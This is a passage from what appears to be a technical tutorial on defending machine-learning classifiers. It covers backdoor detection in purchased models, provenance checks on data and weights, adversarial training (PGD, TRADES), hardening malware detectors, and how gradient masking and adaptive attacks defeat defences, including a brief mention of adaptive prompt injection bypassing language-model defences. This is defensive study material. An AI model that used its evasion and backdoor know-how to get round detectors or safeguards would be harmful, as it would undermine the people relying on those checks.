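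Partition aggregation also protects against backdoors. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), this protection depends on the assumption that the trigger would not work on a network trained on clean data. If the trigger would work on such a network, the attack is evasion, and protecting the training data cannot prevent it.

### Inspecting a finished model

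A company that buys a trained scanner usually has no access to the training data, so it can only examine the model. IARPA's TrojAI programme, which started in 2020, developed software to detect backdoors in trained models. The test teams built 19,264 networks, about half of them with backdoors, and ran the competing detectors on networks their developers had not seen.

Most detectors used one of two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights. It is fast, but it works best on smaller models and when similar models are available for comparison. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small change that pushes many different inputs into the same class, much as an evasion attack does for a single input. If an unusually small change works for one class, the model may have a backdoor. Trigger inversion takes a lot of computing power and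 can fail when the trigger is large, varies from input to input or resembles ordinary data.

Reese and colleagues report the results as AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the best results they list for trigger inversion in six of the test rounds.

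| Models inspected | Date of round | Models in test set | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Question answering | September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Classifiers of Android apps | November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

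The perfect score for language models comes from only 12 models, each either clean or with a trigger that worked more than 95% of the time. The testers then tried the four best detectors on models with less reliable triggers. Results varied widely, and the worst detector did no better than guessing. In a question-answering round, however, less reliable triggers reduced the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

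Hardly any purchased models would have backdoors, so most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it is fairly accurate. If one model in 100 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, only about 8% of the models it flags have backdoors.

Some false alarms come from shortcuts that a network has learned without any attacker, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural Trojans" and note that attackers may be able to exploit them too, so these alarms can still be useful. Many detectors that did well on one round of image classifiers did poorly on another, a weakness they share with malware classifiers.

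A company that finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. One method for image classifiers reduced the success rate of triggers to 7% and kept accuracy on clean images at 96% or higher, but it needed 300 reference images and a collection of other backdoored models to learn from. Reese and colleagues still describe complete removal as an unsolved problem.

They also report that hidden triggers are not currently seen in real attacks, and that scans of public model repositories have found no coordinated campaign. Detectors can miss backdoors, so this is only moderate evidence that there are none.

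### Checking where data and weights come from

Reese and colleagues describe an attack on public data sets whose files are spread across many websites. When one of the domains expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the files, and developers who still trust the address will download the new versions. Developers can prevent this by recording a hash of every file when they first review the data and rejecting any later download that does not match. A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed since the review, so a harmful file that the review missed will still be accepted.

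Purchased weights need similar checks. Researchers have shown that people can be tricked into downloading a tampered model whose name closely resembles that of a genuine one. Real attackers have uploaded models that run malicious code, which is much simpler than planting a backdoor. The company should therefore get the weights from a publisher it can identify, preferably in a format that can store only numbers. It should check their hash or digital signature and first open them on an isolated machine.

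Training a purchased model further on the company's own files does not make it safe. Early research on image classifiers found that backdoors could survive retraining for a new task. The company should check the model's hash again before each installation, because an attacker or employee could have changed the weights since the last check. Reese and colleagues mention security researchers who gained access to private models on the Hugging Face platform, and press reports that an intern at ByteDance sabotaged the training of a model. Recording who changed which files and having a second person approve each change make such sabotage harder.

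### Noisy data in a power grid fault detector

Martinsen and colleagues, at the US Naval Postgraduate School, studied a network that locates faults in a microgrid, a local power grid that can run independently. They simulated a grid with three generators. Each input was 30 numbers, the speeds of the generators measured ten times over one second. The network had to decide whether the grid had a fault and, if so, which two generators it lay between. The training and test sets each contained 18,000 examples.

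The networks that Martinsen and colleagues compared made no mistakes on clean test data. Adding random noise to the test inputs caused errors, and uniform and normal noise had almost the same effect when their mean and spread were the same. Changing the inputs in the direction of the gradient caused more errors, especially at higher noise levels. The researchers refer to "poisoned data", but they altered the inputs after training, so this was evasion. Their results do not show how well the detector would work if an attacker changed its training data.

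Half of the simulated examples contained a fault, far more than in a real grid, so the test does not show what share of alarms would be false there.

The researchers also recorded the mains frequency at a real power outlet while an air compressor switched on and off, and trained networks to recognise when it was running. Added noise had little effect here, possibly because real measurements are already noisy. The researchers cut random 12-second intervals from three-minute recordings, but do not say whether they used separate recordings for training and testing. If they used the same recordings for both, some test examples may have been near-copies of training examples.

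Adding noise to the training data made the simulated fault detector more robust. Each network had its lowest average error on test data with less noise than its training data; for the network trained at a noise level of 0.04, the lowest error was at 0.03. Martinsen and colleagues therefore recommend training with slightly more noise than the operator expects in use. The test used only random noise, so it does not show whether such training also protects the detector against changes made in the direction of the gradient.

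## Training on worst-case inputs

The microgrid researchers added random noise to their training data, but random noise rarely contains the changes that do the most harm. Adversarial training searches for those changes at each step by attacking the current network, then trains the network on the altered inputs.

### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as a maximum inside a minimum:

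$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples. The maximum inside the brackets is the attack described earlier, and the developer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss small.

If the worst loss on an example is below $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), the correct class has a probability above 50% after every permitted change, so the network's answer stays correct. In a deep network, however, software can usually find a large loss but cannot prove that it is the largest.

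For a classifier that computes one weighted sum, the worst case has an exact formula. Let the score be $w \cdot x + b$, and let $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the correct class. The margin $y(w \cdot x + b)$ is positive when the answer is right. As in the earlier weighted-sum example, the attacker does the most damage by moving every input value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

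$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\,(w \cdot (x+\delta) + b) = y\,(w \cdot x + b) - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Suppose the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, the correct class is $+1$ and the margin is 1.0. The absolute weights add up to 3.5. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the attacker changes the three inputs by −0.2, +0.2 and −0.2, which reduces the margin by 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7, to 0.3. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the margin falls by 1.05 to −0.05, and the answer is wrong. The classifier fails once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1.0/3.5, or about 0.29.

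Training has to change the weights relative to one another, because halving them all, along with $b$, would halve the margin as well as the attacker's effect. Suppose one input value favours the correct class by only 0.1 on average. An attacker with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ can make it favour the wrong class by 0.1, so adversarial training tends to reduce the weight on this input, even though it is useful on unaltered data.

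### One training step

Deep networks have no such formula, so Mądry and colleagues search for the worst change with projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name comes from minimisation; here the search climbs.) Each step of the search moves the input by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

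The projection $\Pi$ moves any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 levels out of 255 and used seven steps of 2 levels. One training step then works like this:

1. The software takes a batch of training images and moves every colour value by a random amount within the limit. A value of 120 might start at 117.
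2. It computes the gradient of the loss for every colour value and moves each value by 2 levels in the harmful direction, seven times in all. If the harmful direction is always upwards, the value goes from 117 to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The next step would reach 129, so the projection puts it at 128, where it stays.
3. With the altered images held fixed, the software moves the weights to lower the loss, as in ordinary training.

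If the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum, Danskin's theorem shows that this weight update, when small enough, also lowers the worst-case loss, even though a different change to the input may be the worst one afterwards. Neither condition holds exactly for a network with ReLU functions, but the loss on altered images still fell steadily in the experiments.

To check the search, the researchers ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. It ended at many different altered images with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that the search seldom misses a much worse change nearby, though it doesn't prove this for any particular image. The researchers conjectured that a network trained against this search would also withstand other attacks that rely on gradients.

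Training with a single large gradient step at this limit taught the network to handle only that attack and gave it no robustness against PGD. Small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training would have made them accurate. A large network trained against PGD classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty.

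### Setting the balance with TRADES

The objective above uses only altered inputs, so the developer cannot directly control clean accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) divides the errors under attack into natural errors, where the network misclassifies an input even without an attack, and boundary errors, where it classifies the input correctly but a permitted change can push that input into another class. For the earlier network with a clean accuracy of 94% and a robust accuracy of 56%, the natural error is 6%, the boundary error is 38%, and the robust error, their sum, is 44%.

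Their method, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{loss}(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \text{loss}(f(x), f(x+\delta))\Big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input. The second term measures how far a permitted change to the input can move the output. It does not involve the correct label, so developers can also compute it on unlabelled data. The search for the worst change has to start from a slightly altered input, because the gradient is zero when the altered and original inputs are identical.

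The weight $1/\lambda$ sets the price of instability. As it approaches zero, TRADES becomes ordinary training. In a simple example by Zhang and colleagues, a very large weight leads to a classifier that always gives the same answer, which is perfectly stable and useless. They also trained a medium-sized network on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked it with 20 gradient steps:

| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
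|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The best setting depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an attacker alters a share $q$ of all inputs and every error is equally costly. If a more robust network loses $c$ points of clean accuracy and gains $g$ points of robust accuracy, it makes fewer errors overall when

$$q > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 is worthwhile if attackers alter more than 19% of the inputs, and raising it from 1 to 5 is worthwhile only if they alter more than 47%. These thresholds would be lower for a security system, where a successful attack usually does much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

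*Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, notes that under certain settings TRADES can hide useful gradients from an attack, which makes a network look more robust than it is.

### Overfitting, synthetic data and computing cost

Networks can memorise the attacks on their training images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a network trained on CIFAR-10 with ten attack steps. At epoch 100 (the hundredth pass through the training data), the researchers reduced the size of the weight updates, and robust accuracy on test images rose sharply. It then dropped as training continued, an effect called robust overfitting.

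The simplest remedy is early stopping. Developers set some training images aside, attack them after each epoch and keep the version of the network that classifies the attacked images best. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, describe a well-known recipe that reserves 1,024 images for this. These images must not be part of the final test, because the best score among several hundred versions is partly due to chance.

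More training data also improves robustness, even when the extra images are synthetic. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and 50 million generated images. Using 90% synthetic images instead of only real ones raised clean accuracy from 77.2% to 94.4% and robust accuracy from 56.9% to 73.8%. Part of this gain probably comes from avoiding overfitting, since the researchers trained for 1,000 epochs without early stopping and this type of network needs a lot of data. The electricity company could not easily use this method for its file scanner, because it would need a generator that produces malicious files that work and harmless files that are actually safe.

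Running a seven-step attack inside each training step requires seven gradient calculations before the one that updates the weights, so training takes about eight times as much computation as usual. With ten attack steps, it takes eleven times as much, which fits the statement by Zhang and colleagues that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower. Wu and colleagues trained their largest network for 10,000 epochs on a cluster of Google's specialised processors, at 3.18 updates per second with 1,024 images in each update. If an epoch covers 50,000 images, training took about 43 hours on the whole cluster.

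Researchers have since made one-step training work better, at least for small changes to the input. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. At a limit of 8/255, a one-step method named N-FGSM reached a robust accuracy of 22.7%, close to the 23.8% of ten-step training. At 32/255, its robust accuracy fell to zero, while ten-step training still reached 4.1% and a modified one-step method reached 3.5%. A developer who uses a one-step method therefore needs to check the network against a stronger attack during training.

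### Scores on the public ranking

In the April 2026 copy of the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an ordinary network classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and none under attack. The method of Mądry and colleagues, which the ranking dates to 2018, classifies 87.14% of unaltered images correctly and 44.04% under attack. The leader, published in 2024, improves on both figures, with 93.68% and 73.71%. It is a much larger network, trained with 300 million synthetic images.

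On CIFAR-100, the top network in the RobustBench ranking has a clean accuracy of 75.22% but a robust accuracy of only 42.66%. It misclassifies more than half of the images when an attacker can make small changes to them.

Wu and colleagues report higher scores than either leader, with 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100, and clean accuracies of 95.76% and 82.45%. Their networks do not appear in the April 2026 rankings. They tested the networks with AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks that RobustBench also uses, but such scores can still fall under an attack designed for a particular network. The runner-up on CIFAR-10 scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under an attack adapted to that network.

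Smaller networks still score far below the top of the ranking. In a comparison from *Robust Alignment* (2026), a 2023 method, SOVR, reaches 49.4% on CIFAR-10 and 24.3% on CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer network. An organisation that needs a small, fast model for a camera or control device should not expect the top scores.

Robust accuracy may also have a ceiling. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) summarises a study in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with the size of the network and the data set but levelled off near 90%. One reason was that some altered images also fooled people, so their original labels may no longer be correct.

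### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

RobustBench lists the clean accuracy of each robust network, but a buyer also needs to know what the same network would achieve with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks from RobustBench, in four combinations of data set and attack limit, with that of ordinary classifiers. Each robust network is compared with the best ordinary classifier, a typical one, the best ordinary classifier from the year the robust network was published, and an ordinary network of the same design.

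The comparison with a network of the same design comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training. Bunzel found a match for 184 of the 186 networks, but 94 of these are proxies, meaning ordinary networks of a similar but not identical design. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points, with the number of comparisons in brackets. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

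| Data set and limit | Loss, all matches | Loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 3.5 (20) | 4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 7.6 (96) | 7.9 (41) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 8.5 (30) | 8.5 (30) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 17.5 (38) | 14.0 (10) |

Hardly any robust network did better than the network it was matched with, and the largest advantage was 0.4 points. The averages include old methods, so they overstate how much accuracy the best recent methods lose. On ImageNet, for example, the mean clean accuracy of robust networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024.

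Other features of the comparison make the loss of accuracy look too small. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks at 8/255 were trained on extra data, which their ordinary counterparts may not have had. The ordinary accuracies come from published papers and model collections with different training recipes, and Bunzel deliberately used the older, less accurate recipe for part of ImageNet. Nobody has yet retrained all the pairs under the same conditions.

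The choice of ordinary network as a baseline can change a purchasing decision. The CIFAR-10 leader's clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of the ordinary network in RobustBench. By the break-even formula above, the leader makes fewer errors overall once attackers alter more than about 1.5% of the images. The break-even share would be 7.3% if the baseline were instead Bunzel's best ordinary classifier, which has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, and it also failed on every altered image.

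### Is the trade-off inherent?

Zhang and colleagues constructed a case in which the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. They divided the line from 0 to 1 into strips of width $\varepsilon$ that alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows the strips is always right on unaltered points, but an attacker who can move any point by $\varepsilon$ can always push it into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

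The example is valid, but it differs from most photographs because in it a change of size $\varepsilon$ moves a point into a region where the other answer is correct. A picture of a ship almost always still shows a ship after a change of size 8/255. People still recognise it, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust seems possible in principle.

Weak evidence can create a trade-off in another way. Suppose a classifier has one strong input, which is $+1$ or $-1$ and indicates the correct class 95% of the time. It also has 400 weak inputs that average 0.2 in the direction of the correct class, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The mean of the weak inputs has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$, so its sign is almost always right. An attacker who can move every input by 0.4 can shift this mean from 0.2 to −0.2, so that its sign is almost always wrong. The strong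 input keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses only the strong input is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Choosing this classifier gives up almost five points of clean accuracy, and more training data would not change that.

Only experiments can show how closely real images resemble this example. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, synthetic data improved both clean and robust accuracy, so much of the earlier loss came from too little data. Increasing the TRADES weight from 3 to 6 slightly lowered both accuracies, whereas in the 2019 experiments a higher weight had always increased robustness on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network has higher clean accuracy than the ordinary network in RobustBench, although the two were trained on different data.

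Combining networks also reduces the loss of clean accuracy from robust training. MixedNUTS, an entry in the CIFAR-10 ranking, mixes the outputs of an ordinary and a robust network and reaches 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher than the leader's, but its robust accuracy is four points lower, so some trade-off remains.

The theoretical examples show that some tasks have an unavoidable trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but not how large it is for photographs or files. The measured loss of accuracy is an upper limit on the unavoidable loss, and better methods have repeatedly lowered it. A company choosing among today's networks should still expect to lose some accuracy, and more on tasks with many similar classes.

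### Training malware detectors

For a file scanner, the inner maximum is taken over all modified versions of a malicious file that still work. *Phantomware* (2026) describes this set as discrete and highly constrained. The attack has to choose from a list of complete changes, such as adding a piece of code, instead of following a gradient in small steps.

Another difficulty is that malware detectors often process features of a program, such as the permissions it requests, instead of its bytes. A change to these features may not correspond to any working program, so attacks on malware analysis generally change the program itself, as *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) explains.

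*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts the min-max objective to features that are either present or absent, and allows only changes that preserve the program's function. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) estimates that building and running every altered program would make a full training session take about seven years on the equipment used for the study. It instead alters the reports that describe each program's behaviour, and limits the changes to those that a real program could produce. A defender can do this because training needs only realistic features, whereas an attacker has to deliver a working program.

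*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested adversarial training on seven Android malware detectors, some of them neural networks. The attacks copied pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones. Because they only added code, the malicious behaviour stayed the same.

The researchers trained each detector against one of two attackers. The first, a greedy attacker named APG, searched for the best additions to each app separately. The second had learned by trial and error which additions tend to work. Both had full access to the detector. The table shows how often each attacker succeeded after 15 rounds of training, averaged over the seven detectors.

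| Detector trained against | Success of the learned attacker | Success of APG |
|---|---|---|
| The learned attacker | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training against the learned attacker thus carried over fairly well, on average, to an attacker not used in training, while training against APG did not. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, since APG reused a small number of additions while the learned attacker tried many combinations. However, against one of the seven detectors, APG still succeeded 51% of the time after training against the learned attacker.

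The training reduced the average first-month F1 score on unaltered apps from 80.4 to 74.8 (out of 100). The F1 score over three years rose slightly, from 26.7 to 29.5, perhaps because the altered apps resembled some later malware. Both three-year scores are poor, and aging was a bigger problem for these detectors than the first-month loss from training.

### Attacks left out of training

In the table above, both attackers could add the same pieces of code that the defender used in training. McFadden and colleagues also trained detectors with only half the pieces and then gradually gave the attacker the rest. The learned attacker's success rate rose from 8.7% to 91.3%. For detectors trained against APG, it rose from 49.5% to 96.1%. The protection largely disappeared when the attacker had twice as many changes to choose from, even though the changes were all of the same general kind.

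Zimmerli and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained a network on photographs covered with semi-transparent geometric patterns. The network became more robust to new arrangements of the patterns but not to new colours. People still recognised more than 93% of the images at every level of difficulty. Training an ordinary network on more data would improve robustness only slowly. Across 36 image classifiers, a tenfold increase in training data was associated with an attack success rate about 3 percentage points lower, and some of that difference may come from larger networks.

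Retraining can also remove protection. McFadden and colleagues updated their detectors every month with 400 newly labelled apps, chosen because the detectors were uncertain about them. This raised the hardened detectors' three-year F1 score from 29.5 to 47.9, but it also raised the learned attacker's average success rate from 0.1% to 19.4%. When the researchers included altered apps in each update, the attacker's success rate stayed at 0.6% and the F1 score was 49.0. However, this attacker did not adapt over the three years. In the earlier experiment, an attacker that could adapt to the hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time, so the success rate in real use would probably be higher than 0.6%.

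The electricity company should train its own scanner on files altered in as many ways as it can without breaking them: added text, renamed parts, new packaging and copied code. It should reserve at least one kind of change for the test, because a test with familiar changes would not reveal the weakness that McFadden and colleagues found. Every monthly update should include newly altered files.

The company needs to alter only malicious files during training, since its attackers have no reason to make harmless files look malicious. Training this way can make the scanner raise more false alarms. If the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 1.2%, the company would have about 200 more false alarms a day. The company considers one missed malicious file as bad as 500 false alarms, so the increase would be offset if the training stopped at least two additional malicious files every five days. The F1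 scores of the Android detectors are not enough to determine whether it would, because about 10% of the apps in those tests were malicious, compared with 0.1% of the company's files.

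## Testing a defended network by attacking it

After the electricity company trains its scanner on altered files, testers attack the scanner to find out how well the training worked. They count the malicious files it still catches. When an attack on a file fails, either no permitted change would fool the scanner, or the attack did not find one that would. The count includes both cases, so robust accuracy measured this way is only an upper estimate.

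In symbols, let $A$ be the set of attacks and $a(x)$ the altered input that attack $a$ makes from $x$. Every $a(x)$ belongs to the perturbation set $\Delta(x)$, so

$$\Pr\big[f(x')=y \text{ for all } x' \in \Delta(x)\big] \;\le\; \Pr\big[f(a(x))=y \text{ for all } a \in A\big]$$

The right-hand side is the robust accuracy that testers measure.

### How a defence can hide its gradient

Most strong attacks follow the gradient. A defence can block them by making the gradient useless, even if the network remains as easy to fool as before. Researchers call this gradient masking.

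Multiplying all of a network's scores by a constant can make a gradient-based attack fail without making the network more robust. Suppose scores of 6, 1 and 0 become 600, 100 and 0. The order of the scores doesn't change, so every prediction stays the same and every adversarial example still works. But softmax now gives the wrong classes probabilities of about $10^{-217}$ or less, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss is then zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

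Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published network for CIFAR-10. An attack using the usual loss reduced the network's accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while one using a different loss reduced it to 41.2%.

Other defences mask gradients through their design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways this happens. A defence may include a step with no useful derivative, add randomness, or pass the input through such a long computation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. An attacker can respectively replace the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, average the gradient over many random draws, or rewrite the problem to avoid the long computation. Of nine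 defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference, seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially. Adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on masking.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a masked gradient:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps. The longer search has probably got stuck.
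- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, although an attacker with a copy of the network can do everything an outsider can. Normally black-box attacks are weaker. Djilani (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested 13 of them and found that even the most advanced struggled against simple adversarially trained networks.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs, although it should always succeed.
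- Random changes fool the network where the gradient attack does not.
- Robust accuracy does not fall as the limit $\varepsilon$ grows.

One defence for handwritten digits showed a version of the third sign. Standard attacks did not reduce its accuracy to zero even when they could change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon = 0.5$, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with that limit can turn every digit into the same grey square, which alone would make about 90% of the answers wrong.

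These signs are good reasons to distrust a score, but a defence can mask gradients without showing any of them. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examined a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights and had passed all five checks. On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, with a limit of 4/255, the noise seemed to raise robust accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step, robust accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the defence.

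### AutoAttack

Testers often choose unsuitable settings for their attacks, such as a step size too large or too small. Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which users don't have to tune. Each attack runs only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the previous attacks.

1. The first is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving. It catches networks that looked robust because the tester chose a bad step size.
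2. The second uses the same search with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn. It catches networks with inflated scores.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer instead of the largest loss within a limit. It works on some networks with masked gradients.
4. Square Attack changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradient, so a masked gradient does not stop it.

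The loss in the second attack, in its simplest form, is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. For the scores 6, 1 and 0 this gives −5/6, and for 600, 100 and 0 it gives −500/600, which is the same.

The table shows the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks under each attack, run on its own. The last column gives the robust accuracy reported in the original publication.

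| Network | Clean | Usual loss | Scale-free loss | FAB | Square | All four | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Network with vanishing gradients | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient attacks give similar results and the black-box attack is weaker, as expected. On each of the other networks, at least one attack fails almost completely. For 13 of 49 networks, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was more than 10 percentage points lower than originally published.

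Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. RobustBench excludes networks with zero gradients, randomised networks and networks that run an optimisation for each input, because no standard attack measures their robustness reliably. A buyer who sees an AutoAttack score for such a network should ask for further tests.

### Designing the attack around the defence

In an adaptive test, the tester studies how a particular defence works and builds an attack against it. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with such a test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they selected from leading conferences, using only known techniques (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked. Many developers had reused an adaptive attack from earlier work without changing it to fit their own defence.

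For each defence, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and the code, guessed why the original attack might have failed, tested the guess and revised the attack. K-winners-take-all, the defence in the last row of the table, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can change which values are kept, so the scores jump and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to how they change nearby. The researchers therefore averaged the gradient over 20,000 random nearby points. The robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this defence fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves alone.

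Another defence was designed to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to each input and checking how much the scores moved. This can reveal ordinary attacks, because some produce unusually high confidence and others stop so close to the boundary between two classes that a little noise changes the predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the scores of each altered image match those of a genuine image from another class. The claimed detection rate of 71.4% fell to 17%, and to zero once they also took the noise into account. A company that relies on a detector should therefore test it with attackers who know how it works.

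Researchers in neighbouring fields have since repeated the mistake. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) criticises tests of privacy defences for using fixed attacks with fixed settings, and shows that simple adaptations recover substantially more private information. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks have also bypassed 12 defences for language models. Even a known attack may need its settings retuned for each defence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a test of six defences for control software against one attack with 432 different settings. The best settings against one defence often failed against others.

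Adaptive attacks do not always make a defence collapse. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports an adaptive attack on every part of a defended anomaly detector. On most measures the detector scored 5 to 10 points lower than under a standard attack, though on one of three data sets the adaptive attack was slightly weaker. The researchers conclude that the defence did not break down. However, guessing would rank an anomalous image above a normal one 50% of the time, and under the adaptive attack the detector did so only 55% to 67% of the time, which is too low for a factory to rely on.

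Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests this claim by measuring how well language models break published image defences without human help. If the models become good at it, both thorough testing and attacks will take less effort.

### Three corrected scores

RobustBench lists both the AutoAttack score and the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found. Three CIFAR-10 entries show why the two can differ.

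One defended network consists of an existing robust network and an added part that solves a differential equation for each input. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Its score fell to 64.20% when testers attacked the existing network alone and then showed the altered images to the full network. The existing network scores 66.56% by itself, so the addition seems to have made attacks harder to compute without making the network more robust.

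The second network, the runner-up MeanSparse, is the ranking's leading network with an added operator that suppresses small variations inside it. The operator appeared to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. When testers replaced it with an approximation while computing the gradient, the score fell to 73.10%, slightly below the leader's. On another network, the operator appeared to raise the score from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the same test reduced it to 68.94%. A buyer comparing these networks by their AutoAttack scores would have wrongly concluded that the operator made them more robust.

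The original claim for the k-winners-take-all network was 52.4% robust accuracy, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had done much better than the gradient attacks, one of the warning signs above. They restarted it 30 times instead of running it once, and the score dropped to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. The ranking marks the k-winners-take-all score and the 71.28% as potentially unreliable, but not the 75.28%, so an automatic warning can also miss a problem.

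### A test procedure for the file scanner

AutoAttack changes pixel values and would break most programs, so the electricity company needs its own procedure. The procedure starts with 1,000 recent, unrelated malicious files that were not in the training data. The specification requires the scanner to hold at least 90% of them after changes of up to 50 bytes.

1. **Set the attacker's budget.** The specification limits queries only for testers without a copy of the scanner. For testers with a copy, the company fixes the working time and computing power in advance.
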